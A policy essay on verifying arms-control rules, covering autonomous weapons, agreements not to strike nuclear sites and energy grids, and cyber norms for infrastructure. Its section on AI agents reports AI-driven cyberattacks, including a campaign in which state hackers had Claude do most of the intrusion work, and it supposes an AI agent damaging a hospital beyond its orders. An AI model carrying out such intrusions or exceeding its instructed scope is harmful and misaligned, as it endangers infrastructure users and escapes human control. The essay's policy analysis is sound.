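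The ICRC cites the laser protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before its use becomes widespread. Autonomous weapons resemble blinding lasers in that the same hardware has acceptable and objectionable uses. A treaty could copy the protocol's wording and ban weapons "specifically designed" to choose people as targets. But a manufacturer could then say that its drone was designed to find vehicles and attacked soldiers only by mistake.

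Timing is a more serious difference. Renic argues that the laser ban succeeded because the weapon had become real enough for governments to take seriously. Scharre and Lamberth think that bans are easier before armies depend on a weapon. Both can be right, in which case the best time for a ban is the short period between the first working models and general use. For drones that attack vehicles, that period is probably over. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, the legal scholar Sean Watts also lists wide deployment among the factors that make a weapon hard to regulate.

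A landmine is arguably a crude autonomous weapon, since a person lays it and a sensor later determines when it explodes and whom it kills. Landmines and autonomous weapons both appeal to countries that are short of soldiers and fear a larger neighbour. But campaigners against landmines could point to tens of thousands of civilian victims, while there are very few confirmed cases of civilians killed by drones that selected their own targets. A government can prove that it has destroyed a million mines by inviting people to watch, but it cannot prove that it has deleted software, because it could have kept a copy.

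The submarine rule is the most worrying comparison. Keeping in contact with a drone can expose its operator, much as surfacing exposes a submarine, because the radio signals can reveal where the operator is. In Ukraine, both armies hunt drone operators. The enemy can also make compliance harder by jamming the link, as Britain made it harder for submarines to comply by arming merchant ships. Soldiers could have good reason to break even a clear rule requiring a human order for every attack. Compliance would be much easier for weapons that operate far from jamming or through a secure cable.

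### The objection that autonomy is a general capability

Many sceptics think the laser ban is no precedent, because blinding lasers were a marginal weapon, whereas autonomy could improve almost any weapon. The Hoover Institution adds that expanding bullets and chemical agents were easier to define than autonomous weapons, and that the algorithms behind autonomous weapons also have civilian uses. Scharre shares some of this pessimism. He told 80,000 Hours that armed forces will change according to what works on the battlefield, and that there will be strong pressure to take people out of some decisions.

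But lasers are a general technology too. Armies use them to measure distances, guide bombs and communicate, and the protocol did not restrict any of those uses. So the objection rules out a ban on all autonomy in weapons, but not a ban on one use of it.

It is hard to find a use of autonomous weapons that armies have little need for. They would want to keep autonomous attacks on infantry, because infantry hold much of the front line in a war like Ukraine's. A ban on weapons that select people by sex, age or ethnic group would be closer to the laser protocol and would probably hold for similar reasons, but most of the autonomous weapons that worry campaigners would remain legal.

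### The four questions

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Submarine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How clear is the definition?** | Fairly clear, but it depends on what the designers intended | Clear, with exceptions for mines set off by vehicles | Clear |
| **What trace does a violation leave?** | Eye injuries, which a legal laser might also cause | Mines and casualties, though old mines can be confused with new ones | Sunken ships, survivors and radio reports |
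| **What do checks reveal?** | Nothing, because there are none | The size of stocks and the location of minefields | Little, because the evidence comes from the attack itself |
| **What does a cheater gain?** | Little beyond what legal weapons offer | A cheap defence against invasion | Safer submarines and the chance to cut off an enemy's supplies |

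## Agreements not to strike nuclear sites and power grids

Rules against striking infrastructure protect targets without banning weapons, much as the 1936 submarine rule protected merchant ships without banning submarines. States have tried to protect infrastructure through general law, by exchanging lists of sites, and by announcing truces that cover a whole category of targets, such as energy. The best-kept of these agreements is an exchange of lists, although it covers sites that neither side has had much reason to hit.

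### What the law of war protects

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives. An object counts as one if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A power station that supplied only homes would fail this test. But most large power stations feed a grid that also supplies arms factories and the railways that carry tanks, so an attacker can often argue that they pass. Even then, the attacker must avoid excessive civilian harm.

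Article 54 protects things that civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock, drinking water and irrigation works. States may not destroy these to deny them to civilians. The protection does not cover supplies that feed only the enemy's armed forces, or objects that directly support military action, unless attacking those objects would probably starve civilians or force them to leave. The article does not list electricity as an example. Water pumps depend on it, but an attacker could say that it cut the power to stop trains rather than to deny civilians water.

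Article 56 gives stronger protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. According to the ICRC's *Works and installations containing dangerous forces*, states may not attack them, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. Reprisals against them are also illegal. A nuclear power station loses this special protection only if its electricity gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. For a dam to lose it, the dam must also be used for more than its normal function.

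An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law website, criticises Article 56 for protecting nuclear power stations but no other nuclear sites. Article 56 would not have protected the Iranian uranium enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, even if it had applied.

The protocol did not apply, because none of the three countries had ratified it. India, Pakistan and Turkey have not ratified it either. Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France have, but Britain and France declared that they could not guarantee absolute protection to the sites covered by Article 56. The basic ban on attacking civilian objects binds every state as customary law, but the United States does not accept that the detailed rules in Article 56 are also customary law.

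### The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its enrichment plant. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) recounts that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would retaliate against nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders publicly promised in 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their foreign secretaries signed a binding agreement on 31 December 1988, which took effect in January 1991.

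The one-page agreement, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), requires each country to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. These include research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and large stores of radioactive material, so the agreement protects many sites that Article 56 leaves out. It also has no exception for sites that support military operations. Every 1 January, each country must tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations.

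The agreement does not provide for inspections or a body to hear complaints. Pakistan wanted regular meetings on how the two sides were carrying it out, but India suspected that Pakistan would use them to introduce inspections, and Pakistan dropped the request.

### What the lists prove

Diplomats in Islamabad and New Delhi simultaneously handed over the lists of nuclear installations on 1 January 2026, according to the Pakistani foreign ministry's *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that it was the 35th consecutive exchange. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the agreement the only bilateral one that India and Pakistan have unfailingly carried out.

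Once a site is on the list, the other government can't claim it didn't know the site was protected. But nobody can tell from a list whether it is complete. Mehmood argues that leaving out a site is not a violation, because each country may choose what to declare. The agreement's text hardly supports this, since it requires each country to report "its nuclear installations and facilities" and mentions no exceptions. Mehmood's reading fits the two countries' practice better than it fits the text, as neither government has publicly accused the other of an incomplete list. The ban on attacks formally covers unlisted sites too, but an attacker could plausibly say it hadn't known what they were.

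All the lists are secret except those from 1999. These give coordinates only to the nearest minute, and for some sensitive sites they give the coordinates of a nearby town instead. Mehmood estimates that each point represents a circle with a radius of three to six kilometres, or an area of up to 113 square kilometres. Each side can therefore mark a site as protected without revealing enough for the other to aim at it. This answers critics who worry that the lists could help an enemy plan a surprise attack, and it avoids much of the trade-off between transparency and security.

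Mehmood presumes that both armed forces enter the coordinates into their weapons as places not to strike, though nothing public confirms it. Because a listed point may be several kilometres off, a pilot can't tell from it which building to spare, so an air force would have to avoid everything within that distance of it.

The agreement did not end suspicion between India and Pakistan. In May 1998, on the day of its first nuclear tests, Pakistan called in the Indian high commissioner and, citing intelligence reports, warned against an attack on its nuclear sites. India replied that it would honour the agreement, and American officials concluded that an attack was unlikely.

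### The May 2025 conflict

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, with air strikes and drones, after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. No nuclear facilities were damaged, and NTI's *Risky Business* credits the two countries' 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Fear of retaliation is at least as good an explanation, since both countries have nuclear weapons and neither had bombed the other's nuclear sites before the agreement.

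Whether India came close to breaking the agreement is disputed. Scroll's *No radiation leak at any Pakistan nuclear facility, says global atomic agency* reports that India said it had struck the air base at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills. Social media users claimed that India had also hit an underground nuclear store in the hills. In TWZ's *Claims swirls as India and Pakistan assess results of latest conflict*, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti denies this. He thanked a questioner for telling him that the hills housed a nuclear installation and added, "We did not know about it."

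The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation (The Week, *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA*, 2025). That makes a serious hit on nuclear material unlikely, but a bomb could block a tunnel without causing a leak. Outsiders don't know whether Pakistan had declared the site, so they can't compare Bharti's remark with the list.

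Pakistan accused India of damaging a hydroelectric project on the Neelum river, which India denied. The 1988 agreement does not cover dams, and neither country is a party to Protocol I.

India proposed a wider agreement in 1994 and 1998 that would also have protected cities and economic targets. Pakistan's armed forces are much weaker than India's, and Mehmood explains that Pakistan relies partly on the threat of striking such targets to deter an invasion. Pakistan answered the first proposal by asking India to move troops, missiles and long-range aircraft away from its cities, and India did not agree. Promising to spare cities would have weakened Pakistan's ability to deter an attack much more than India's, while the promise to spare nuclear sites affects both countries about equally.

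### The 2025 pause in energy strikes

Russia and Ukraine each gain from hitting the other's energy sites. Russia attacks the power grid, mainly in winter, and Ukraine attacks oil refineries.

On 18 March 2025, Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump by telephone that he would halt such attacks for thirty days. The White House announced a ceasefire on "energy and infrastructure", while the Kremlin's version was "energy infrastructure". Only the American wording could have protected railways and ports. A week later, the Kremlin published a list of the types of target covered, such as refineries, pipelines, substations and hydroelectric dams, but did not name any particular place. Russia counted the thirty days from 18 March, while Ukraine, which had not taken part in the call, counted from 25 March.

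Both sides soon alleged violations. When a gas metering station burned near Sudzha, a Russian town where Ukrainian troops had been fighting, each blamed the other. Ukraine said that a Russian strike had cut off power to 45,000 people in Kherson. By mid-April each government had accused the other of dozens of attacks. They had not appointed a monitor to investigate complaints, so they sent them to the United States. The Kremlin then announced that the month was over.

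The Atlantic Council's *Trump’s energy sector ceasefire could be good news for Putin’s war machine* called the pause a calculated concession whose timing appeared to favour Russia. Russia gave up strikes on the grid just as winter was ending, while Ukraine would have had to spare refineries that earn Russia money all year.

### The truces of 2026

In late January 2026, during severe cold, Trump said that Putin had agreed to another pause. It lasted a few days. On 2 February, hours after Trump again spoke of Putin's promise, Russia launched its largest barrage of the year so far (FDD's *Russia Bombards Ukraine Ahead of Peace Talks, Ending Brief Energy Truce* (2026)). According to RBC-Ukraine's *Energy truce was tactical move, ISW explains* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded that Russia used the pause to stockpile missiles and attacked transport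 instead.

It isn't clear that Russia changed its behaviour. PRIO's *‘Energy truce’ could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal* points out that Russia usually followed a massive attack with five or six days of smaller ones, so the truce looked like an ordinary lull. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a truce is as likely as not, and that five quiet days would always happen with a truce and 80 percent of the time without one. Five quiet days should then raise the observer's estimate only from 50 to 56 percent. If three quiet weeks would also always happen with a truce, but only 5 percent of the time without one, they should raise it to 95 percent. Short truces are therefore hard to verify even when every strike is visible.

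Trump claimed in September that Russia and Ukraine had accepted a new energy ceasefire. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, replied that Ukraine would stop its strikes only if its partners secured a "genuine" Russian commitment (Meduza's *Trump claims Moscow and Kyiv agreed to an energy ceasefire* (2026)).

Trump announced another ceasefire on 11 October, and Zelensky said he had learned of it from the media. A White House official said it covered only refineries (Fornusek, 2026, *'We have one refinery'*). Ukraine has a single refinery, which Russia had badly damaged long before, so a truce on refineries would have restrained only Ukraine. Zelensky offered to stop Ukraine's strikes if Russia also spared the power grid. The next day he accused Russia of violating the ceasefire, while the Kremlin said talks were still going on (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Zelensky Accuses Russia of Breaking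 Energy Ceasefire as Kremlin Says Talks Ongoing*).

Attacks may have eased briefly. Russia hit no Ukrainian energy targets on 13 October, for the first time since the announcement, according to *Russia hits no energy targets in Ukraine for first time* (Reuters, via KSL). *Russia and Ukraine keep ignoring Donald Trump* (Cook, 2026) reports no recorded Ukrainian strikes on refineries for several days, though Russia disputes this, and says Ukraine resumed them on 15 October. In the first full week of November, Ukraine counted 128 Russian attacks on its energy sites. Russia then rejected an energy truce at talks in Abu Dhabi, Zelensky told reporters (24 Kanal).

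### Named places and broad categories

An officer can check a proposed target against a list of protected places in seconds, and the other side can do the same after an attack. If the agreement instead protects a category such as "energy infrastructure", officers have to judge each target. On 9 November, for example, Ukraine said it had hit a plant near Saint Petersburg that makes fuel for Iskander missiles. Few people would call that plant part of Russia's energy supply, but a substation that powers only a railway is a harder case. Each side can decide such cases in its own favour and then treat the other's response as the first violation.

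Listing protected sites works best when there are few of them and they can't move. A power grid has thousands of substations and transformers, and Ukraine's engineers keep rerouting power as Russia destroys them. A complete list would be long and soon out of date, and a short one would still allow an attacker to black out a city by hitting unlisted sites. Ukraine would also hesitate to tell Russia which substations matter most.

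*Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* (Atalan, 2026) proposes a compromise with a narrow registry of targets, independent verification by satellite, and graduated responses, so that one violation need not end the truce. The registry might contain only large power stations and refineries. Russia and Ukraine already know where these are, so the registry could give exact coordinates, unlike the lists that India and Pakistan exchange. But it would also have to require similar sacrifices from both sides, since unequal sacrifices were the problem with a truce on refineries.

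### Why visible strikes remain disputed

People can see a burning refinery from the next town, and satellites can detect its heat. But damage alone may not prove an attack. PRIO notes that much of Ukraine lost power during the truce of early 2026 because its worn-out grid broke down.

Even a definite hit on a protected site may not violate an agreement. The India-Pakistan agreement forbids actions "aimed at" causing damage, so intent matters. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. If it had struck a reactor, India arguably would not have broken the agreement. In Ukraine, jamming sends drones off course, and those shot down by air defences fall on whatever is below, so either side can blame an embarrassing hit on the other's defences.

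Under the general law, a court must also consider what the attacker knew and expected. In 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over strikes on Ukraine's grid. The judges accepted that some sites might have been military objectives, but found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. Evidence about nuclear plants raises similar problems. A Yale Law School report on Russian forces at a Ukrainian plant found that witnesses had described shooting there, but not how it could have released dangerous radiation.

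An agreement could avoid many of these disputes by forbidding any hit on a listed site, whatever the reason. Governments would then be responsible for accidents, which would encourage them to keep their weapons well away from those sites but might also make them less willing to sign.

### Whether a rule about targets should mention AI

A rule against hitting a named power station doesn't need to mention AI. The damage is the same whether an officer or a program chose the target, and investigators can establish that the station was hit without defining autonomy or examining a drone's software. Mentioning AI could even weaken the rule, because an attacker could claim that a person had chosen the target.

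AI makes the wording about intent more important. Suppose an operator sends a drone after fuel trucks, and its software mistakes a transformer for one. The operator did not aim at the transformer, so a government could call the strike an accident, and could do so repeatedly. A rule that covered every hit, intended or not, would remove that excuse for both faulty software and faulty missiles.

Rules that name specific places are also easier to apply to autonomous weapons than rules based on legal categories. Programmers can give a drone a map of areas to avoid much more easily than they can program it to judge whether a substation gives significant support to military operations. The map would work only if the drone could determine its location, and jamming often disrupts satellite navigation. The same rule could cover hackers who shut down a listed site, but investigators would have no crater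 or wreckage to examine.

### The four questions

The gains from attacking probably explain more of this record than the clarity of the rules does. Drone attacks nearly halved Russia's oil refining in November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*. Ukraine has few other ways to do so much damage to a larger enemy.

| | Protocol I | India-Pakistan lists | Russia-Ukraine energy truces |
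|---|---|---|---|
| **How clear is the definition?** | Clear for dams and nuclear power stations, apart from the exceptions; unclear for grids | Clear for listed sites; disputable for others | Unclear, because the parties never agreed on what was covered |
| **What trace does a violation leave?** | Visible damage, but little evidence of what the attacker knew | Visible damage, except perhaps underground | Fires and blackouts, which can have other causes |
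| **What do checks reveal?** | The attacker's intelligence and reasons, if a court can get them | Only rough locations | Little, if satellites do the checking; a detailed registry would show which sites matter most |
| **What does a cheater gain?** | Often a real military advantage | A setback to the rival's nuclear programme, at the risk of nuclear war | For Russia, cold and dark Ukrainian cities; for Ukraine, less Russian fuel and revenue |

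## Rules against cyberattacks on infrastructure

A hacker can shut down a power station without causing damage visible in satellite images. The main international rule against doing so is one sentence in a 2015 UN report, and it is not legally binding. That year, the United States and China also agreed not to steal business secrets by hacking, and Chinese intrusions into foreign companies became much less frequent for a while.

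### The 2015 norm

Experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, wrote the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). It recommends eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under one, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that break international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or disrupt the services it provides to the public. Under others, a state should not knowingly let attackers use its territory, and should help other states that request it when their infrastructure is under attack.

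On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling on all states to be guided by the report. In 2021, the UN OEWG, a working group open to every member state, repeated the norm on infrastructure. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, found no state that had explicitly opposed the eleven norms in the UN talks of 2021 to 2025, though Cuba and Iran questioned the norms' legitimacy because so few states had taken part in writing them.

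Another group of United Nations experts said in 2021 that critical infrastructure could include energy, water, health care, finance, transport and elections, but left each state to decide what counted. The American list has 16 sectors and includes film studios and casinos.

### The permanent UN forum

On 11 July 2025, after four years of talks, UN members agreed by consensus to set up the Global Mechanism, a permanent body on cyber security and the first of its kind (Meyer 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). It covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with weaker defences. It meets every year and will hold a review conference every five years (Digital Watch, *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*). Its first full session on substantive issues took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, and UNODA, the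 UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the Mechanism's thematic groups to meet from 7 to 11 December.

States in the new body are continuing an old disagreement over whether to adopt a binding treaty. Russia and several allies want one and have proposed a draft. Canada, Germany, the United States and others reply that the real problem is states ignoring existing norms. According to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by NAIIS, a Russian association for information security, Russia pressed for binding agreements again in July. It also proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices and improvements to a directory of officials whom governments can contact about an incident.

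Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, warned that requiring unanimity could slow the body down and weaken whatever it produced. The earlier talks support that worry. Several states proposed new norms, including some on AI, but Kastelic reports that the talks ended without agreement on any.

### What the norm leaves out

Read literally, the infrastructure norm forbids almost nothing new, because it covers only activity "contrary to" international law. The 2015 report adds that the norms do not restrict anything the law allows. Governments also disagree about what the law forbids in peacetime. France considers that an unauthorised intrusion into its computer systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has argued that sovereignty is not a separate rule that an intrusion could break. In practice, the norm is useful mainly because a government can cite it when criticising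 an attack, without first settling these legal arguments.

The United States promoted the norm as a rule for peacetime. In war, the law allows attacks on a power station that qualifies as a military objective, so on that reading the norm would not forbid a cyberattack on one. But Kastelic notes that several governments have cited cyberattacks during armed conflicts as examples of states failing to follow the norms.

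The norm covers damage and disruption, but not breaking into a network. A spy who wants to copy a utility's files and a saboteur who wants to cut off its customers may get in the same way and stay for months. They differ in what they intend to do next, and the same access can serve both purposes. International law does not generally prohibit spying, and few governments that spy extensively want it to.

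### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid

On the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Most had it back within six hours, after engineers restored the supply by hand. The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months.

A clearer violation would be hard to find, because the attack hit civilians in winter and was plainly deliberate. Russia also couldn't argue that the attack was lawful in wartime, because it denied taking part in the fighting that had been under way in eastern Ukraine since 2014.

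Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the blackout within days. In December 2016, hackers cut off part of Kyiv's power for about an hour. The first penalties for the earlier blackout came only in 2020, when the European Union sanctioned a unit of Russian military intelligence in July and American prosecutors charged six of its officers in October. Russia denied responsibility throughout.

The attack also shows that a state may gain little from a cyberattack on a power grid. Russian missiles have since left millions of Ukrainians without power, often for much longer. A blackout of a few hours would be more useful to an attacker at a critical moment, such as the start of an invasion, and that use is the main fear about the Chinese intrusions in the United States.

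### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft and the American government reported that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft called Volt Typhoon, had broken into infrastructure companies in the United States, including on Guam, where American forces would be important in a war over Taiwan. In February 2024, American agencies said the group's victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and that it had kept access to some for at least five years. One victim was a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers had access to the network for more than 300 days.

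The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, partly because its targets, such as a small town's water utility, held little of interest to spies. This inference is reasonable, but the public evidence does not include an order to attack or any actual disruption. Even if the inference is right, China may not have violated the 2015 norm, because the hackers had not damaged or impaired anything.

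China's foreign ministry called the first report a "collective disinformation campaign" by the United States and its allies. In 2024, a Chinese government agency that investigates computer viruses claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group, and that American officials had invented the story to obtain funding. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were ambiguous, but the Americans present took them as an indirect admission and a warning.

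The United States may have done much the same. In 2019, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially disruptive software in Russia's power grid. Donald Trump denied the report. Both countries may want to keep such access as a deterrent, which only works if the other side knows or suspects that the access exists.

A rule against preparing attacks would probably have to forbid any intrusion into certain networks, whatever the purpose. The easiest networks to protect this way are those that a saboteur might target but that hold few secrets, such as those of water utilities, because governments would lose little intelligence by staying out of them. They would lose much more by staying out of telephone companies' networks. Another group of Chinese hackers, Salt Typhoon, broke into several American telephone companies and collected call records and some officials'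 conversations, which are valuable intelligence.

### The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial theft

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington on 25 September 2015 that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own companies compete. They also arranged a hotline and regular meetings between ministers. The G20 countries made a similar commitment that November.

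The agreement did not cover spying on governments. Earlier that year, the United States had discovered that hackers, probably Chinese, had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office. American officials were furious but did not claim that the theft broke any rule, since their own agencies would have done the same to China given the chance.

*Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of intrusions fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

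The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. FireEye mentioned several other possible causes:

- In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Security firms had also begun to publish detailed accounts of Chinese groups, which made the hacking more embarrassing.
- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption. He had his own reasons to stop officers from hacking companies for private profit.
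- In the weeks before the summit, American officials threatened economic sanctions, which may have done more than the agreement itself.

The real fall may also have been smaller than FireEye reported, because the company could count only the intrusions it detected. It noted that the remaining hackers were more selective, and better hackers are harder to catch. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported Chinese attempts to break into at least seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the summit. The first came the day after the two leaders made their promise.

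The charges and the threat of sanctions probably persuaded Xi to restrain an activity he already wanted to control, and the agreement gave him a dignified way to do it. This would also explain why the restraint did not last. In November 2018, after Trump started a trade war with China, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month, the United States charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that managed other firms' computer systems. China called the accusations fabricated.

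The dispute was partly about the purpose of the theft. A stolen aircraft engine design can help both an air force and a commercial aircraft manufacturer, and the agreement forbade the theft only if it was meant to help the manufacturer. To prove a violation, the United States would have had to show where the design went inside China.

Still, the agreement is one of the few cases in which outsiders could measure compliance with a cyber rule, which they did by counting intrusions over several years. A government can disown any one hacker, but it would have trouble explaining why hundreds of intrusions started or stopped together.

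### How attribution works as verification

Nobody inspects hacking units, so governments check compliance by trying to identify who carried out each attack. Investigators compare the tools, servers and working habits in one attack with those in earlier ones. This comparison may show that one group was behind several attacks, but finding out who employs the group usually requires secret intelligence, such as an intercepted message. Dutch agents reportedly broke into a Russian group's network in 2014 and used a security camera to watch the hackers arrive for work.

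A government then has to decide whether to accuse anyone publicly. The United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures in less than a month. It took about eleven weeks to blame Russia for disabling satellite modems at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, an attack that also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. It took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide.

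Some of this delay is political. In February 2022, the United States and Britain took only three days to accuse Russia of disrupting Ukrainian banks, because they wanted to draw attention to the coming invasion. But even three days may be too long for a leader who has to decide during a crisis whether to retaliate.

States have not agreed on a standard of proof for blaming a cyberattack on another state. The 2015 report says that accusations "should be substantiated", and that an attack coming from a state's territory may not be enough to prove the state was behind it. Kastelic reports that Russia wanted to require proof by "undisputable technical facts". China has called accusations without proof "irresponsible and unscientific", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, which describes the traditional American approach as "trust us". American criminal charges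 provide more detail, but prosecutors need only probable cause to bring them. The accused rarely leave Russia or China, so courts rarely test the evidence.

Cuba, China and Pakistan have supported creating an impartial international body to determine who is responsible for cyberattacks. Other countries would be more likely to believe such a body than an enemy of the accused. However, the body would need intelligence that only a few governments have, and they would be reluctant to share it because revealing how they know something could lose them the source. In arms control, the inspected state is usually the one that risks exposing its secrets, but here the accuser takes that risk.

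Russia and China have an interest in demanding proof that their accusers cannot safely publish. But governments have been wrong about intelligence before, and a rule that let any state punish another on secret evidence would be easy to abuse.

### What AI agents change

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers are combining publicly available hacking programs with cheap AI models to make agents that work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that these agents exploited only familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary security measures would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

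On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that largely automated campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI did not identify the attackers, and reports that the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, has responded to "numerous" such attacks, including on infrastructure organisations.

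Both warnings describe break-ins and stolen data, and neither reports a blackout or a failed water supply. They are therefore better evidence that AI helps attackers break into these organisations than that it helps attackers shut them down. That may change, as RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an NCSC forecast that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old equipment across Britain's infrastructure.

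The effect on speed is already large. An earlier FBI alert, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), described intrusions that took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. The hackers who caused Ukraine's blackout spent months inside the networks, where defenders could have noticed them. An attacker who could prepare within a day would have less need to keep access in peacetime, so a rule against keeping such access would matter less.

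AI also lets one group attack many more targets. Few hackers used to bother attacking a small utility, but an AI agent can try thousands of them. The same FBI alert described people with little expertise using AI to attack many targets at once. With more attacks to investigate, governments may have to leave more of them unexplained.

For now, the NCSC finds AI attacks easy to detect because the agents generate so much activity. But investigators must still work out who ordered an attack, which is harder when attackers share tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators think there is a 25 percent chance that a certain state was responsible, then find a tool that appears in 80 percent of that state's attacks and 2 percent of everyone else's. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 93 percent. If the tool becomes popular and appears in 60 percent of everyone else's attacks, finding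 it raises the probability only to 31 percent. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one popular AI tool.

Companies that run AI models can sometimes detect cyberattacks that use them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. China denied involvement. Anthropic could detect the operation because the hackers were using its service, and could not have done so if they had run an open model on their own computers.

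States could also blame a software fault for a cyberattack, because the 2015 norm covers only damage that a state causes "intentionally". If a government's AI agent shut down a hospital, the government could claim, perhaps truthfully, that it had ordered the agent only to look around the hospital's network. A rule that also covered unintended damage would remove this excuse, as it would for drone strikes on listed sites.

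### Putting nuclear command off limits

A list of protected targets could be clearer than a general norm. In June 2021, after criminals based in Russia forced the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline, Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 types of infrastructure that should be off limits to cyberattacks. The list covered most of the economy, so it did little to narrow the rule. The two governments held some talks on cybercrime, which ended after Russia invaded Ukraine.

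A much narrower rule would protect only nuclear command and control. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, proposed in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) that states agree not to intrude into these systems at all. The case for it is that a government that found hackers in its warning or launch systems could not tell whether they were spying or preparing to disable its weapons. In a crisis, it might decide to launch while it still could. Even the attacker therefore has a reason to stay out of these systems, which it rarely has with a power grid.

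Danzig's version also avoids the problem of intent, because it would forbid spying as well as sabotage. But governments would lose intelligence about the forces that threaten them most. Some of that intelligence is reassuring, since a government has less reason to panic if it can see that its rival is not preparing to attack.

The boundaries of nuclear command are also unclear. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, showed in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so hacking them in a conventional war carries the same risk of misunderstanding as the satellite attacks that Lin describes. The states could exchange lists of protected systems, as India and Pakistan do with nuclear sites, but a list of the computers that control nuclear weapons would help an attacker far more than the rough location of a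 reactor. They could instead protect a few well-known types of system, such as early-warning satellites.

Violations would be hard to confirm because a government that found an intruder in its nuclear systems would be reluctant to announce that they were vulnerable. It would at least have a short list of suspects, since few states have both the skill and the motive, though AI could lengthen that list.

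A state that expected a nuclear war could gain enormously by disabling its enemy's weapons first with a cyberattack. The attack would also be very risky, because the state could hardly test it beforehand, and a partial success might provoke the launch it was meant to prevent. In ordinary times, both sides have good reason to comply with an agreement against such attacks, much as they do with the promise to keep launch decisions human, but the agreement would be hardest to keep in the kind of crisis it was made for.

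### Requiring a person's approval

Governments could also promise that a person would approve every destructive cyber operation. Some already require such approval for their own reasons. A secret American directive from 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked, required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. Trump relaxed these rules in 2018 so that commanders could act faster.

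A rule requiring a person to approve cyberattacks would need to specify what that person approves. NotPetya's makers presumably approved its release, but the program then spread by itself to shipping companies, hospitals and a chocolate factory in Tasmania. An AI agent might choose its targets during an attack, as an autonomous weapon does. In the campaign that Anthropic reported, people made only about four to six important decisions per intrusion. A meaningful rule would require a person to approve each target and the expected effects, and would forbid programs that could spread beyond the approved target.

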